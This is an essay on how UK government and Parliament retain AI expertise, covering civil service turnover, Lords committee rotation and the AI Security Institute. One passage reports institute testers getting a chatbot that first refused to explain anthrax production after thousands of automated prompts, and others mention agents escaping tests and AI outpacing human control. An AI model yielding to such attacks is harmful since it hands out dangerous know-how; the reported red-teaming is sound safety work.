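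None of the committee's later AI reports was about severe risk, so newcomers had much less reason to read the LLM report's chapters on it. House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee pages from the summer of 2026 show the committee working on other subjects. It had been hearing evidence on the BBC's charter since June, and it launched an inquiry into the Online Safety Act on 27 July, the month of the attack on Hugging Face. It had probably planned both before anyone knew about the attack. Other parts of Parliament continued to look at AI, including the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which reported on it in 2026.

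### What new members bring

The January 2026 rotation is a good argument for bringing in new members. Healy and Wheatcroft left, but Lord Tarassenko joined. He is an Oxford engineer whose declared interests include the Alan Turing Institute and advising a company on machine learning. None of the members who wrote the LLM report had declared any work in AI research. If the committee returned to severe risk, Tarassenko could tell when a witness's technical claim made no sense. That might be more useful than keeping two members who remembered the 2023 hearings.

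New members also have less reason to defend old conclusions. Nine months after the LLM report, Stowell told the House that the report's overall assessment looked sound. She may well have been right at the time, but it is awkward for a chair to say that a forecast she signed needs replacing. Keeley could reopen the question without admitting that she had been wrong.

Rotation also lets more peers serve on committees. Gardiner said committee places were highly sought after, and a House with hundreds of members has few other ways to use their knowledge. Each peer who rotates off takes some understanding of AI into debates and votes on bills, where it may be useful even if the old committee never consults them.

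A committee can get these benefits without replacing most of its members at once. Hodgson wanted about a third of the members to leave each year, so that newcomers could learn from those who stayed. Lord Forsyth, who had chaired the Economic Affairs Committee, thought chairs should arrange this by asking some members to leave early or holding a ballot. The Conduct Committee had already drawn lots. But members who volunteered to leave would lose a year on a committee they liked in order to help future members.

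### Who left the Lords in 2026

Life membership depends on the law, and the House of Lords (Hereditary Peers) Act 2026 ended the remaining hereditary peers' right to sit when the parliamentary session closed on 29 April. According to the House of Lords Library, there were 85 hereditary peers in March, and 29 of them received life peerages, which allowed them to stay or return. Ministers accepted the opposition's argument that it relied on the experience of hereditary peers, both on committees and on the front bench. The parties and groups chose whom to nominate for life peerages, and the government did not require them to preserve expertise on any subject.

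For AI the results were mixed. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI until the 2024 election, and Viscount Colville, a member of the communications committee throughout the copyright inquiry, both received life peerages. Colville's seat on the committee lapsed in the meantime, but the committee kept his knowledge because members arranged for him to stay involved. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Minutes of the 1st Meeting* (2026) show that they agreed to invite him to private meetings and send him papers until the House formally reappointed him.

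Lord St John of Bletso served on the 2018 AI committee and returned for the follow-up in 2020. He retired in March 2026, after more than 47 years in the House. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, who led a debate in January on keeping advanced AI under control, lost his seat in April and was not on the list of new life peers. They can still advise former colleagues but can no longer table amendments or question ministers in the House.

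More peers may leave, as Labour's 2024 manifesto proposed that they retire at the end of the Parliament in which they turn 80. The Act did not set a retirement age, and the government signalled that it would reform the House in stages, according to the New Law Journal. Committees could plan for retirements at a set age more easily than for deaths or sudden resignations.

It would also remove Lord McNally, a member of the communications committee who was born in 1943. In the 2025 debate he recalled serving on the cross-party committee that examined plans for the Communications Act 2003 and the creation of Ofcom, the communications regulator. He said the government had listened to that committee despite having a large majority, and he urged ministers to treat a proposed parliamentary working group on AI and copyright the same way.

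## Why do civil servants change posts so often, and what does it cost in expertise?

Civil servants change posts often because pay and promotion reward them for it. In 2024–25, half of Britain's senior civil servants had been in their current role for less than 2.7 years, up from 1.9 years three years earlier (Senior Salaries Review Body, 2026). An official who changes posts hands over the files and starts learning about something else, whereas a peer who leaves a committee can still speak about AI in the House of Lords. Critics have complained about the effects of these moves since at least 1968.

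### A model that reformers keep declaring dead

Romeo credits Northcote and Trevelyan's 1854 report with establishing the generalist civil servant, although the two men were trying to get rid of amateurs. William Gladstone, then Chancellor, had commissioned the report because patronage could no longer supply the people needed to run a fast-modernising country. Their proposal that everyone start on the same terms also made it easier to treat recruits as interchangeable.

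A century later, critics called the recruits amateurs too. The Conversation's *The British civil service faces a great Brexit challenge* describes the traditional generalist as a "gifted or enlightened amateur" who pursues ministers' broad objectives as a facilitator, mediator and arbiter. Lord Fulton, who led a landmark 1968 study of the civil service, was harsher, complaining that "key men rarely stay in one job longer than two or three years" before moving on, often to very different work (quoted in Sasse, 2019, *First degree churn*).

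Reformers in the 1980s and 1990s added that the civil service was short of management skills. In 2012 the government declared the generalist model "dead" in its Civil Service Reform Plan and promised a workforce with much more subject expertise, as Sasse recounts in *The government is right to want to reduce civil service turnover*. The workforce plan for 2016 to 2020 still said that officials should develop deep expertise and not move too often, according to the Institute for Government.

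In July 2022 the government told officials in the two lower grades of the senior civil service that it expected them to stay in a post for at least three years, though their contracts don't require it. The Senior Salaries Review Body thinks the policy may be one reason senior officials now stay longer.

Sasse says earlier reforms failed because the leaders responsible moved on, politicians turned to other things, or nobody had thought the plans through. Frequent moves at the top have therefore made it harder to reduce turnover further down.

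### Why officials move

An official who has worked on AI policy for two years, is good at it and would like to stay may still have a financial reason to leave. She can see and apply for vacancies across the civil service at any time. Before 2010 her pay would probably have risen every year regardless of her performance, but the government ended those automatic rises to save money. Officials now typically start a new grade at the bottom of a wide pay band, and most cannot move up it without changing jobs, according to Keenan and Thomas in *Fundamental changes are needed to address civil service frustration*. According to Sasse, she could get 10 per cent more by switching to another team or department, while her manager has little to offer her for staying.

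Departments set their own pay below the senior grades, so some moves between departments bring an especially large raise. The most junior officials earn a median of £38,460 at the Department for Transport and £24,200 at the Ministry of Justice, according to *Whitehall Monitor 2026* (2026), an annual study of the civil service by the Institute for Government, a think tank.

An official who turns down the extra money for moving posts may damage her reputation. One official told researchers that after 18 months in a role they had been advised to move on or risk being considered a "dud". Another joked that after six months in a department it was time to look for something else. Ambitious officials can see that permanent secretaries, who head departments, reached the top by working in several of them. A speaker at a 2019 event covered by the FDA, the union for senior officials, said specialists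 can soon hit a "career ceiling".

The rules for promotion into the senior civil service add another incentive to move. Officials promoted from inside get either the minimum salary for the new grade or 10 per cent more than before, and cannot negotiate as external candidates can. Recruitment firms told the Senior Salaries Review Body that "pay tourism", in which officials leave the civil service and return as external candidates, is common. An official who spent the time away at an AI company might return knowing more, but that would be an accidental benefit of a badly designed pay rule.

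Managers have few ways to stop a move or reward somebody for finishing a project, and departments compete for the same people. Sasse found that several departments lacked basic information about their staff and very few held exit interviews, so they could not have explained why people were leaving.

Former officials and unions disagree about how much pay contributes to turnover. Lord O'Donnell, a former Cabinet Secretary, called churn "fundamentally an issue of pay", according to the FDA union. Dave Penman, the union's general secretary, agreed that people move because they have no other way to raise their salaries. But he said that the flaws in the system predated the pay restraint of the 2010s, and that targeted rises for a small group would be a superficial fix (Johnstone, 2019, *Cabinet Office and MHCLG top staff turnover league table*).

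The history supports Penman's view that the problem is old, since Fulton complained about stays of two or three years more than four decades before the 2010 pay rules. Better pay for staying would help, but ambitious people will probably keep moving as long as promotion panels prefer candidates who have worked in many places.

Sasse describes rapid turnover as mainly a London problem, and says that elsewhere some officials stay too long and become unproductive because they have nowhere to go. Fewer than 1 per cent of officials in the Scottish and Welsh governments move to another part of the civil service each year. Senior officials and people who work on policy, the two groups who advise ministers on AI, switch posts most often.

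### What it costs

The Institute for Government's *Moving on* (January 2019), by Sasse and others, combined workforce data with interviews and compared the UK civil service with those of other countries and with private companies. About 9 per cent of officials left the civil service each year, which is not high. But the Cabinet Office lost a quarter of its staff in 2017–18, counting moves to other departments, and the Treasury was regularly losing about a fifth. Johnstone reports that turnover at professional services firms was 12 to 14 per cent.

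Excess turnover cost an estimated £36 million to £74 million a year in recruitment, training and lost productivity, according to research summarised in *Moving on* (2019) by Ireland's Institute of Public Administration. Most accounts give only the upper figure. Even that is modest for an organisation as large as the civil service, at about £140 a year for each of today's 520,000 officials. The estimate leaves out the cost of bad advice and failed projects, which is probably much higher but also much harder to measure.

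Sasse reports that of 73 major projects in the government's portfolio from 2012 to 2016, only four kept the same senior official in charge throughout, and more than half had three or more. A £3 billion scheme for paying farmers had four in three years. Universal Credit, which merged several benefits, had five. He says the two projects wasted almost £200 million between them. Turnover can't be the only cause, because officials also leave or lose their jobs when projects are already failing. But the National Audit Office found that each new head of the farm scheme brought different priorities, which made the scheme harder to carry out.

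The researchers also found policy teams that had changed almost completely within about three years. These included the Treasury team responsible for welfare spending, which was £179 billion a year when Sasse wrote, and a housing ministry team working on homelessness. Lord Freud, who was welfare minister for six and a half years, said he had seen the "third, fourth, fifth generation" of officials arrive in the same area, and that the department kept no corporate knowledge. Ministers usually rely on officials to remember what happened before they took office, but Freud had been there longer than the officials advising him.

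The Cabinet Office later pointed out two mistakes in *Moving on*. The paper said that senior officials stay in post for less than two years on average, when the data showed that they had been in post for less than two years so far. If everyone stayed exactly four years, a survey on any given day would find them two years in, on average. The median of 2.7 years also counts time served so far, rather than the full time officials spend in a post. The second mistake was to describe some senior officials as moving to other departments when the figure included people leaving the civil service.

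When officials change posts, departments can quickly lose knowledge gathered for an emergency. Officials had spent months preparing for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal in March 2019. The deadline moved to October, and by summer many of them were writing handover notes before starting new jobs. The Institute for Government warned in *The UK will probably never be as ready for no deal* that the government would probably be less prepared in October than it had been in March. Attention to AI risk peaked twice, three years apart, so officials had much longer to move on than in the seven months between the Brexit deadlines.

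### Who leaves, and which moves nobody counts

Civil servants can leave the service, move to another department, or change posts within their own. All three moves can take an official away from work on AI, but the published figures for the whole civil service cover only the first two. The Institute for Government calculates turnover by dividing the number of people who leave or change department in a year by the average number employed.

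| Group and year | Left | Changed department | Changed post within department | Total counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All officials, 2021–22 | 8.8% | 4.8% | Not published | 13.6% |
| All officials, 2023–24 | 7.5% | 5.2% | Not published | 12.7% |
| All officials, 2024–25 | About 7% | About 2% | Not published | 8.9% |
| Senior officials, 2023–24 | 11.6% | 4.4% | 3.6% | About 20% |
| Senior officials, 2024–25 | 10.2% | 3.9% | 3.7% | About 18% |

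For senior officials, "left" includes people who went back to a junior grade after a temporary promotion. The split for all officials in 2023–24 comes from Civil Service World's *Proportion of officials leaving the civil service falls*.

Most of the drop from 12.7 to 8.9 per cent came from fewer moves between departments, and the Institute for Government suspects that recruitment freezes were responsible. During a freeze, a department often advertises a vacancy to its own staff first, then to the rest of the civil service if nobody suitable applies, and only then outside the government. Officials who would once have gone to another department may have changed teams inside their own instead. An AI team loses its expert either way, but the figures don't count moves within a department, so they may overstate the improvement.

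Keenan and Thomas expect people to start moving again when the freezes end, because the incentives haven't changed. In the 2024 staff survey, only about half of officials planned to stay in their organisation for at least three years.

The annual civil service statistics miss even more, because their count of leavers excludes transfers and loans between departments, according to the Cabinet Office's *Quality and Methodology Information for Civil Service Statistics 2026* (2026). An official who moved to the Treasury to work on pensions after three years on AI risk would not count as a leaver.

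Senior officials changed posts within a department almost as often as they moved between departments. The Senior Salaries Review Body warns that departments record internal moves in different ways and that the true number could be significantly higher. Nobody has published comparable figures for more junior officials, who do much of the detailed policy work.

DSIT, which led on AI until July 2026, had the fifth-highest turnover of 17 main departments in 2024–25. Its place in the Institute for Government's ranking implies a rate between 10.5 and 14.7 per cent. The Cabinet Office, which now houses AISI, ranked one place higher. The Cabinet Office usually has high turnover, partly because it borrows officials who later return to their own departments. It also planned to shed 1,200 people by May 2027, far more than the 454 who left the civil service from there in 2024–25.

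The reorganisation that abolished DSIT could increase turnover. The Institute for Government partly blames the high turnover of 2023–24 on the creation of DSIT and two other departments in 2023. Official figures covering DSIT's abolition should come out in summer 2027.

Technical experts often leave government entirely. In 2024–25, 8.8 per cent of senior officials in digital, data and technology jobs resigned, compared with 3.7 per cent of all senior officials, according to the Senior Salaries Review Body. Those jobs are the closest category to AI specialists in the figures for senior officials. Unlike a generalist who moves from an AI team to another government post, an engineer who resigns may go to work for a company the government is trying to supervise.

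### How quickly a team forgets

Some simple arithmetic turns annual turnover into an estimate of how much a team will remember. If a share *t* of its members leaves each year, and everyone is equally likely to go, the share of the original team still there after *n* years is:

(1 − *t*)^*n*

If 25 per cent of a team's remaining original members leave each year, about 42 per cent are left after three years (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75). If 12 per cent leave each year, about 68 per cent are left.

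| Annual turnover | Still there after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 88% | 68% | 53% |
| 18% | 82% | 55% | 37% |
| 25% | 75% | 42% | 24% |
| 50% | 50% | 13% | 3% |

With annual turnover of 12 per cent, about seven in ten of the officials who worked on the Bletchley summit in 2023 would still have been in the team in autumn 2026. With turnover of 25 per cent, only about four in ten would.

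The method works fairly well for senior officials as a group. About a third of them left or changed roles in 2022–23, followed by about 20 per cent and then about 18 per cent in the next two years. Multiplying the shares who stayed each year gives 44 per cent still in the same role after three years, with half having left or changed roles after about 2.7 years. That matches the median in the Senior Salaries Review Body's data, though partly by luck, since the senior civil service was growing and some internal moves went unrecorded.

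A department's average turnover can greatly understate turnover in a single team. The Treasury's welfare team had almost none of its members left after three years, although the department was losing only about a fifth of its staff each year. At that rate, the team would have kept about half its members. Even if one in ten had stayed, the team would have been losing more than half its people each year on average. Some of them probably moved to other Treasury teams, so the department's figures would not have counted them as leavers.

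Assuming that everyone is equally likely to leave can also overstate how much expertise a team loses. Suppose five members of a ten-person team never leave, and half of the other five posts change hands each year. Turnover is still 25 per cent, but after three years five or six of the original ten will remain, rather than four. Many teams have a few people who stay, and they may remember most of what the team knows.

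Officials often leave together. A reorganisation, an exit scheme or a popular manager's departure can remove several within weeks, and there may then be nobody left to explain the files to newcomers, even if average turnover over several years looks moderate.

The formula also counts people rather than what they know. Suppose only one official remembers why ministers turned down a particular safety rule. At 25 per cent turnover, the chance that she leaves within three years is 58 per cent. If two officials remember and they leave independently, the chance of losing both in that time is about one in three, or about one in ten at 12 per cent turnover. A team with high turnover can therefore considerably reduce the risk of losing important knowledge by ensuring that at least two people have it, but this takes time that a busy manager may not have.

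### The case for moving people around

At an Institute for Government event described in Grama and Thomas's *The end of the civil service generalist is welcome*, three people with experience of government defended some of what generalists do. They were Tamara Finkelstein (then head of the civil service's policy profession), Patrick Vallance (then science minister) and Aaron Maniam (of Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government). All three thought the old idea of the generalist was outdated, so they were not defending current levels of turnover, but they wanted to keep the generalist's skills and a moderate amount of movement between posts.

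Finkelstein said the civil service values generalists as fixers who can get things done in a complicated political setting. They know how Parliament works, what a minister needs and which other department could block a plan. Vallance considered this a professional specialism. Maniam said that Singapore's senior administrators, sometimes called generalists, are specialists in the business of government.

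This skill is as useful for AI as for anything else. Ministers added their rules on AI incidents to an existing cyber security bill so that they didn't have to wait for a separate one. A good generalist would spot that sort of opportunity. But the official drafting the clause also has to know what counts as a near miss when an AI agent escapes from a test, and years of work on other bills won't teach them that. An AI team therefore needs both kinds of knowledge, though not necessarily in the same person.

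Finkelstein also called the generalist a "systems thinker", someone who sees how the parts of a problem affect one another. This is a good argument for AI officials having worked in other departments. A former Home Office official may realise that a safety rule for AI companies would affect the police, and someone from the Treasury may know why a similar scheme ran out of money. But officials who have gained this breadth by holding several posts don't need to keep moving, and someone could work in three departments and then spend five years on AI.

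Maniam said that a healthy level of movement helps correct "turf-minded" decisions, in which officials protect their own department's interests. This matters for AI because responsibility for it has moved between departments, and the business and culture departments still have a stake in it. Officials who have worked in two of these departments should find it easier to see when a dispute is really about who gets the budget.

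A related argument is that rotation prevents capture, in which officials come to share the views of the industry they deal with. Only a few companies develop the most advanced AI models, and an official who has negotiated with them for ten years may trust them too much or hope to work for one. Regular moves break up those relationships.

But a newcomer can also be captured. An official who has just arrived from transport policy needs somebody to explain how developers test their models, and the developers are happy to do it. She has not dealt with them before, so she has no memory of which earlier promises they kept. Replacing experienced officials with people who rely on the companies for basic information would make it easier for those companies to shape the rules. Rotation protects best against capture when the new official already knows the subject from somewhere else, such as a university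 or another regulator.

Experienced officials also tend to have better contacts outside industry. Maniam said that when Singapore lengthened the postings of its top officials, the people they dealt with "loved this". Grama and Thomas think less churn would strengthen the networks between government, companies and universities. But Vallance saw some value in officials "moving around a bit" to find out what else there was.

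### Does experience go stale faster in AI?

An official who studied AI agents in 2023 might have concluded that they were too unreliable to carry out a long cyber attack, and might still have been telling ministers so in 2026. Colleagues might have deferred to her because she had been there longest. A newcomer without fixed opinions might have asked for recent test results.

This is a serious objection to very long postings but a weaker argument for frequent moves. A newcomer has to learn how models work, what the tests measure and who can be trusted to interpret them, while also keeping up with changes in the subject, whereas an official already in the job only has to keep up. If she falls behind, her manager can send her to talk to the people testing the latest models, which takes much less time than training a replacement. Rotation is more useful when an official has become stubborn, because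 someone who has spent years defending voluntary testing may be reluctant to tell a minister that it no longer works.

Policy officials increasingly use large language models, and Grama and Thomas point out that officials need to know their subject to check the output. If a model's summary of companies' safety commitments included one that no company had made, an experienced official would probably notice, but someone who started last month might put it in a briefing for the minister.

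Sasse estimates that most people become fully productive after about a year in a job and stay that way for about three more. By that measure, an official who moves after 18 months is fully productive for only six months, compared with three years for one who stays four years. The estimate also suggests that moving on after about four years is sensible, though the right length varies from person to person. Someone who joined an AI team in the month of the Bletchley summit and stayed that long would still have been there in autumn 2026, with a year left to train a successor.

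## Has the government kept its AI specialists?

The government has kept several of the people who built up its AI work in 2023, but it has closed, merged or renamed almost every body they worked for. AISI has survived, although in three years it has had two names, two parent departments and at least four directors. It is also the main exception to the generalist rule, because it hires people for what they know about AI and pays them much more than most officials earn.

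### Six bodies in eight years

| Body | Started | Purpose | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office for AI | 2018 | Officials who made AI policy for the business and culture departments | Joined DSIT in 2023; became its AI Policy Directorate in February 2024 |
| Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation | 2018 | Advice on the ethical use of data and AI, with a board of outside experts | Board closed in 2023; the staff became DSIT's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit in February 2024 |
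| AI Council | 2019 | Advice to ministers from people in business and universities | Closed in 2023 with no direct successor |
| Frontier AI Taskforce | April 2023, as the Foundation Model Taskforce | Research on the most advanced models and their risks | Became AISI in November 2023 |
| AISI | November 2023 | Testing advanced models | Changed its name in February 2025; moved to the Cabinet Office in July 2026 |
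| Prime Minister's AI Taskforce | July 2026 | AI strategy, growth and the use of AI in public services | Still operating |

The Office for AI probably lost the least expertise, since its officials already worked in DSIT and kept making policy under another name. The AI Council and the ethics centre's board consisted of outsiders. When ministers closed them, the government still had their reports, but the members no longer had a regular reason to advise it. The Frontier AI Taskforce passed on much more, because AISI took over its researchers and its chair, Ian Hogarth. Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, presented the new institute to the public in DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*.

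Two of these changes came in February 2024, the month the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published its report on large language models. The committee complained that ministers were relying on existing regulators to deal with AI but were too slow to give them the tools to do so. It wanted the government to move faster in resourcing the central teams that were supposed to support those regulators.

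None of the six bodies has a basis in law. In 2018 ministers said they would give the ethics centre one, but they never did. They made the same promise about AISI in 2025, in a response to MPs that Radmore summarises in *Government responds on governance of AI*, and had not kept it by December 2026. A law would not stop researchers from resigning, but it would prevent a Prime Minister from closing the institute without a vote in Parliament. Andy Burnham needed no such vote to abolish DSIT.

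When Burnham set up his AI Taskforce, the government said it would learn from the pandemic's Vaccines Taskforce and claimed to be putting AI at the centre of government for the first time, according to Tech.eu's *UK government AI Taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance launches* (2026). In their announcement, ministers overlooked the closer precedent of the 2023 taskforce, which had copied the same vaccine model and whose chair had reported directly to the Prime Minister. However, they put Ollie Ilott, who remembered that taskforce and had been AISI's first director, in charge of the new one, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

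The government has also moved other AI teams between departments. In July 2024 DSIT took over the Government Digital Service and the Incubator for AI, a small team that builds AI tools for public services, from the Cabinet Office. Two years later the government gave responsibility for public-sector AI adoption back to the Cabinet Office and sent the Government Digital Service to the culture department. Its fact sheet on the changes doesn't mention the Central AI Risk Function, the DSIT team that kept the private register of AI risks, so a peer with questions about the register couldn't tell from it which department to ask.

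Each move takes time away from the work. Raconteur cites an Institute for Government estimate that a new department costs at least £15 million up front and far more in lost productivity.

### Three technology secretaries, then none

| Period | Prime Minister | Technology secretary | AI minister |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 to July 2024 | Rishi Sunak | Michelle Donelan (Chloe Smith covered her maternity leave) | Viscount Camrose, from March 2023 |
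| July 2024 to September 2025 | Keir Starmer | Peter Kyle | Feryal Clark |
| September 2025 to July 2026 | Keir Starmer | Liz Kendall | Kanishka Narayan |
| July 2026 onwards | Andy Burnham | Post abolished | Kanishka Narayan, now attending Cabinet |

The three technology secretaries lasted about 14 months on average, less than half the three years the government expects senior officials to stay in a post. Kyle became business secretary, so the government kept what he had learned, but in another department. On 20 July 2026, his first day in office, Burnham removed Kendall, and ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department* reports that he also abolished her post.

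Narayan is the exception. He became a junior minister for AI and online safety in September 2025 and kept the AI brief when the Prime Minister, the technology secretary and the department all changed, according to The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*. By December 2026 he had held it for 15 months, already longer than Clark did.

New ministers often give officials new instructions. In 2024–25 DSIT had no published list of outcomes to aim for. It agreed three in April 2025 and replaced them with four that December, after Kendall had arrived, according to the annual report it published days before Burnham took office (DSIT, 2026). AI security came under "technology you can trust", an outcome with a particular focus on children's health online. The report's overview gives only one key indicator for that outcome, the share of adults who say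 they have met harmful content or behaviour online, so an official could do excellent work on dangerous AI models without affecting that figure.

### How DSIT brought in expertise

DSIT's main way of getting specialists quickly was secondment, which means borrowing them from their employers. More than 100 outside experts joined its teams, including the AI policy team, in the year to March 2025, according to DSIT's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024–25* (2025). The core department employed over 3,000 people, but the newcomers could still make a real difference to a small team. However, people on secondment normally go back to their employers.

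In January 2026 Meta paid $1 million for a group of AI fellows to spend a year building tools for transport, policing and national security, according to DSIT's *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services*. The tools are open source, so officials can keep working on them after the fellows leave. That makes the scheme better at retention than most short placements. But it trains people to apply AI, which does not necessarily teach them to judge whether a frontier model is safe.

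The civil service found it harder to recruit permanent specialists. The Commons Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that about half of the digital and data posts the civil service advertised in 2024 went unfilled. A year later, DSIT's ten principal risks still included a shortage of skills, particularly digital skills. During the same year, DSIT closed another risk on the list, that its organisational resilience would decline. It also turned its AI group into one for "Emerging Technology and AI" from 1 April 2026, but less than four months later the department no longer existed.

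### Why people join AISI

Four specialists at AISI spent a day in spring 2026 trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. It refused their direct questions but complied after they used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report carried by the Indian Express, describes the test and the team's leader, Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American computer scientist who chose AISI over a technology job in San Francisco after studying at Harvard. A conventional civil service career would probably not have put him in that post so early.

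The AI Security Institute (AISI) competes directly with universities and AI companies for AI specialists. On its website, it tells applicants that it can "operate like a startup" and that its senior staff include former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. AISI's own recruitment page had eight entries in October 2026. Several were standing invitations to express an interest, including one for research directors. An applicant can therefore join a particular research team rather than enter a grade and wait for a posting.

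AISI pays its staff, excluding senior leaders, up to £145,000 a year by adding an allowance for technical skill to an ordinary civil service salary. That maximum is almost three times the most that the Commons health committee offered its policy specialist. Many of AISI's staff still turned down packages worth millions of dollars from AI companies, which no plausible government pay scale would match. Hogarth also gave up money by selling his stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest. The company was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023, and by the time the New York Times spoke to him, it could soon be worth $900 billion.

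These specialists presumably come for the work and the colleagues, and because they think the risks matter. After joining AISI as director, Adam Beaumont similarly described colleagues from around the world who had "answered the call" (Beaumont (2025), in *Our 2025 year in review*). But some at AISI call their time there a "tour of duty", which suggests they don't expect to stay.

The published staff totals don't show how long AISI's specialists stay. The New York Times counted roughly 100 employees in 2026, while DSIT and AISI both reported over 100 technical staff, which would make the whole institute somewhat larger. Either number is consistent with few people leaving or with many leaving and being replaced quickly. If everyone stayed for exactly two years, AISI would have to hire about 50 technical specialists a year to keep 100, and nobody who had joined by the Bletchley summit would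 still be there. If they stayed for four years, it would need to hire only 25 a year, and most of those hired after the summit could still be there.

AISI can preserve some of its knowledge even if people leave quickly. It has tested more than 30 advanced models, so a newcomer can compare the latest with earlier ones. Its researchers run many of their tests on Inspect, software that AISI built and released for free, and which DSIT calls an international reference point for such work. A new engineer can rerun an old test exactly as a predecessor did. But the code doesn't show why the team abandoned other tests, or how worried it was by a result just below the threshold, unless somebody wrote that down too.

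### Who has led AISI, and where they went

Ilott came to AISI from the Prime Minister's private office, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, came from OpenAI, so between them they knew both Whitehall and the AI companies. Both have since moved, but they have stayed in or close to government.

In August 2025 Leung also became Starmer's adviser on AI and began splitting her time between AISI and Downing Street, as the government announced in *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025). She gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), she stayed on as AISI's vice-chair and as security adviser to the AI Taskforce, alongside a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. The government could therefore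 still get her advice, but she no longer worked for it full-time. It had not yet chosen a new AI adviser to the Prime Minister.

Beaumont, formerly a top AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, took over as director in 2025, and the New York Times still described him as interim the next spring. By 29 November 2026 AISI had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the letter to Burnham about the pace of AI. De Zoete had advised Sunak on AI in 2023, when the government was setting up AISI. He left government and came back, which is a form of retention, but turnover figures count only his departure.

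Hogarth warned in July that reorganisations make civil servants leave. Within about four months, the institute had a new pair of directors and no longer had Leung full-time. These changes are weak evidence for Hogarth's warning, because Leung gave a personal reason and Beaumont's post had been temporary. A few prominent careers also don't show what happens to the researchers under them, who probably get more job offers from AI companies than from Downing Street.

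Companies do recruit from the government's wider circle of advisers and politicians. Matt Clifford, another former AI adviser to Starmer, took the lobbying role at Anthropic that troubled Chi Onwurah. Sunak, who created AISI, became an adviser to both Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025. A company that hires such people gets someone who knows how the government thinks about AI and whom to call there. The government gets nothing equivalent unless people also move from companies into government, as Leung did in 2023.

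### What Parliament can learn from AISI

MPs can learn from AISI most easily by reading what it publishes. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, drew on two years of tests in fields such as cyber security, chemistry and biology, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. AISI released its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model just six days after the company announced it, and was the only government body outside the United States with access to the model for safety testing.

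AISI shares much of its other research only with certain agencies and companies. It has good reasons for this. A full account of how the team got the chatbot to talk about anthrax would help anyone who wanted to do the same, and companies might stop cooperating if AISI published every weakness before they could fix it. But members of Parliament can't tell whether AISI has withheld a result because it is dangerous or because it is embarrassing.

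AISI's researchers have no information from developers about how the leading models are trained, and AISI has no power to demand it. Its tests can show what a finished model does but may not explain why the model does it.

MPs and peers can also put written questions to ministers, with mixed results. In July 2025 an MP asked whether AISI would get statutory powers. Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems and did not mention AISI, although the government had promised six months earlier to put it on a statutory footing. Three months later a peer asked about giving AISI binding regulatory functions, and Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, described its research and also referred to existing regulators. In September 2026 Lord Goldsmith asked about talks with other governments on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable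 than people. Wood (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, said that AISI shares the latest information on models with its counterparts abroad, especially on national security, but did not say what that information contains.

Ministers sometimes tell Parliament about changes after announcing them elsewhere. Kyle announced AISI's new name at a security conference in Munich on 14 February 2025 and wrote to Onwurah about it ten days later, in *Letter AI Security Institute*. AISI's remit also narrowed. It would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech and would set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, according to DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. Kyle insisted that AISI's work would not change. A committee with its own record of AISI's work on bias could have tested that claim.

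The most serious gap is in which models AISI is allowed to test. In May 2024 the Commons science committee praised AISI's "impressive and growing" team but expressed "major concern" that the institute could not access developers' future models, Research Professional News reported. In June 2026 a minister assured peers that AISI had seen two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, before their release. The peer who replied said that President Trump had since given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to cut off all non-US citizens (House of Lords' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

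In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. Sir Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised this at Prime Minister's Questions. Burnham spoke about the dangers and benefits of AI in general and invited members of all parties to join the discussion, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said that AISI was still working with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. As LBC reports them, neither reply confirmed or denied the Financial Times report. By October the US block had ended and AISI was testing the latest models again, according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*.

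More than two years earlier, MPs had asked for the names of developers that refused access. If ministers had agreed to publish them routinely, Davey would not have needed a newspaper report to know what to ask.

In a four-page letter dated 29 November, AISI's directors told Burnham that existing safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that nobody had reliable evidence they would work on much more capable systems. They believed that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it, but stressed that they were highly uncertain, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) shows that Downing Street published the letter on the afternoon of 30 November, the day Burnham read from it to MPs.

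That is much faster than Parliament normally gets advice from officials, and Burnham deserves credit for it. But he chose to release this letter because it supported what he wanted to say. A Prime Minister might withhold a future letter in which officials warned that the government's own policy was dangerous, and MPs would have no way of knowing it existed.

### Should one body hold so much of the knowledge?

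AISI is the best evidence that Whitehall can keep specialist knowledge when it tries. Ordinary departments spread their experts across teams, so one resignation can leave a team with nobody who understands the subject. AISI's 100 specialists work in one place, where they can check one another's work, teach newcomers and attract other good researchers. It has lasted through three Prime Ministers and a change of department. Money has also helped. Mint's *AI oversight* puts AISI's annual budget at about £66 million, compared with $10 million for the equivalent American agency. In November 2026, Downing Street announced another £500 million from the Budget to cover both testing frontier AI and strengthening cyber defences.

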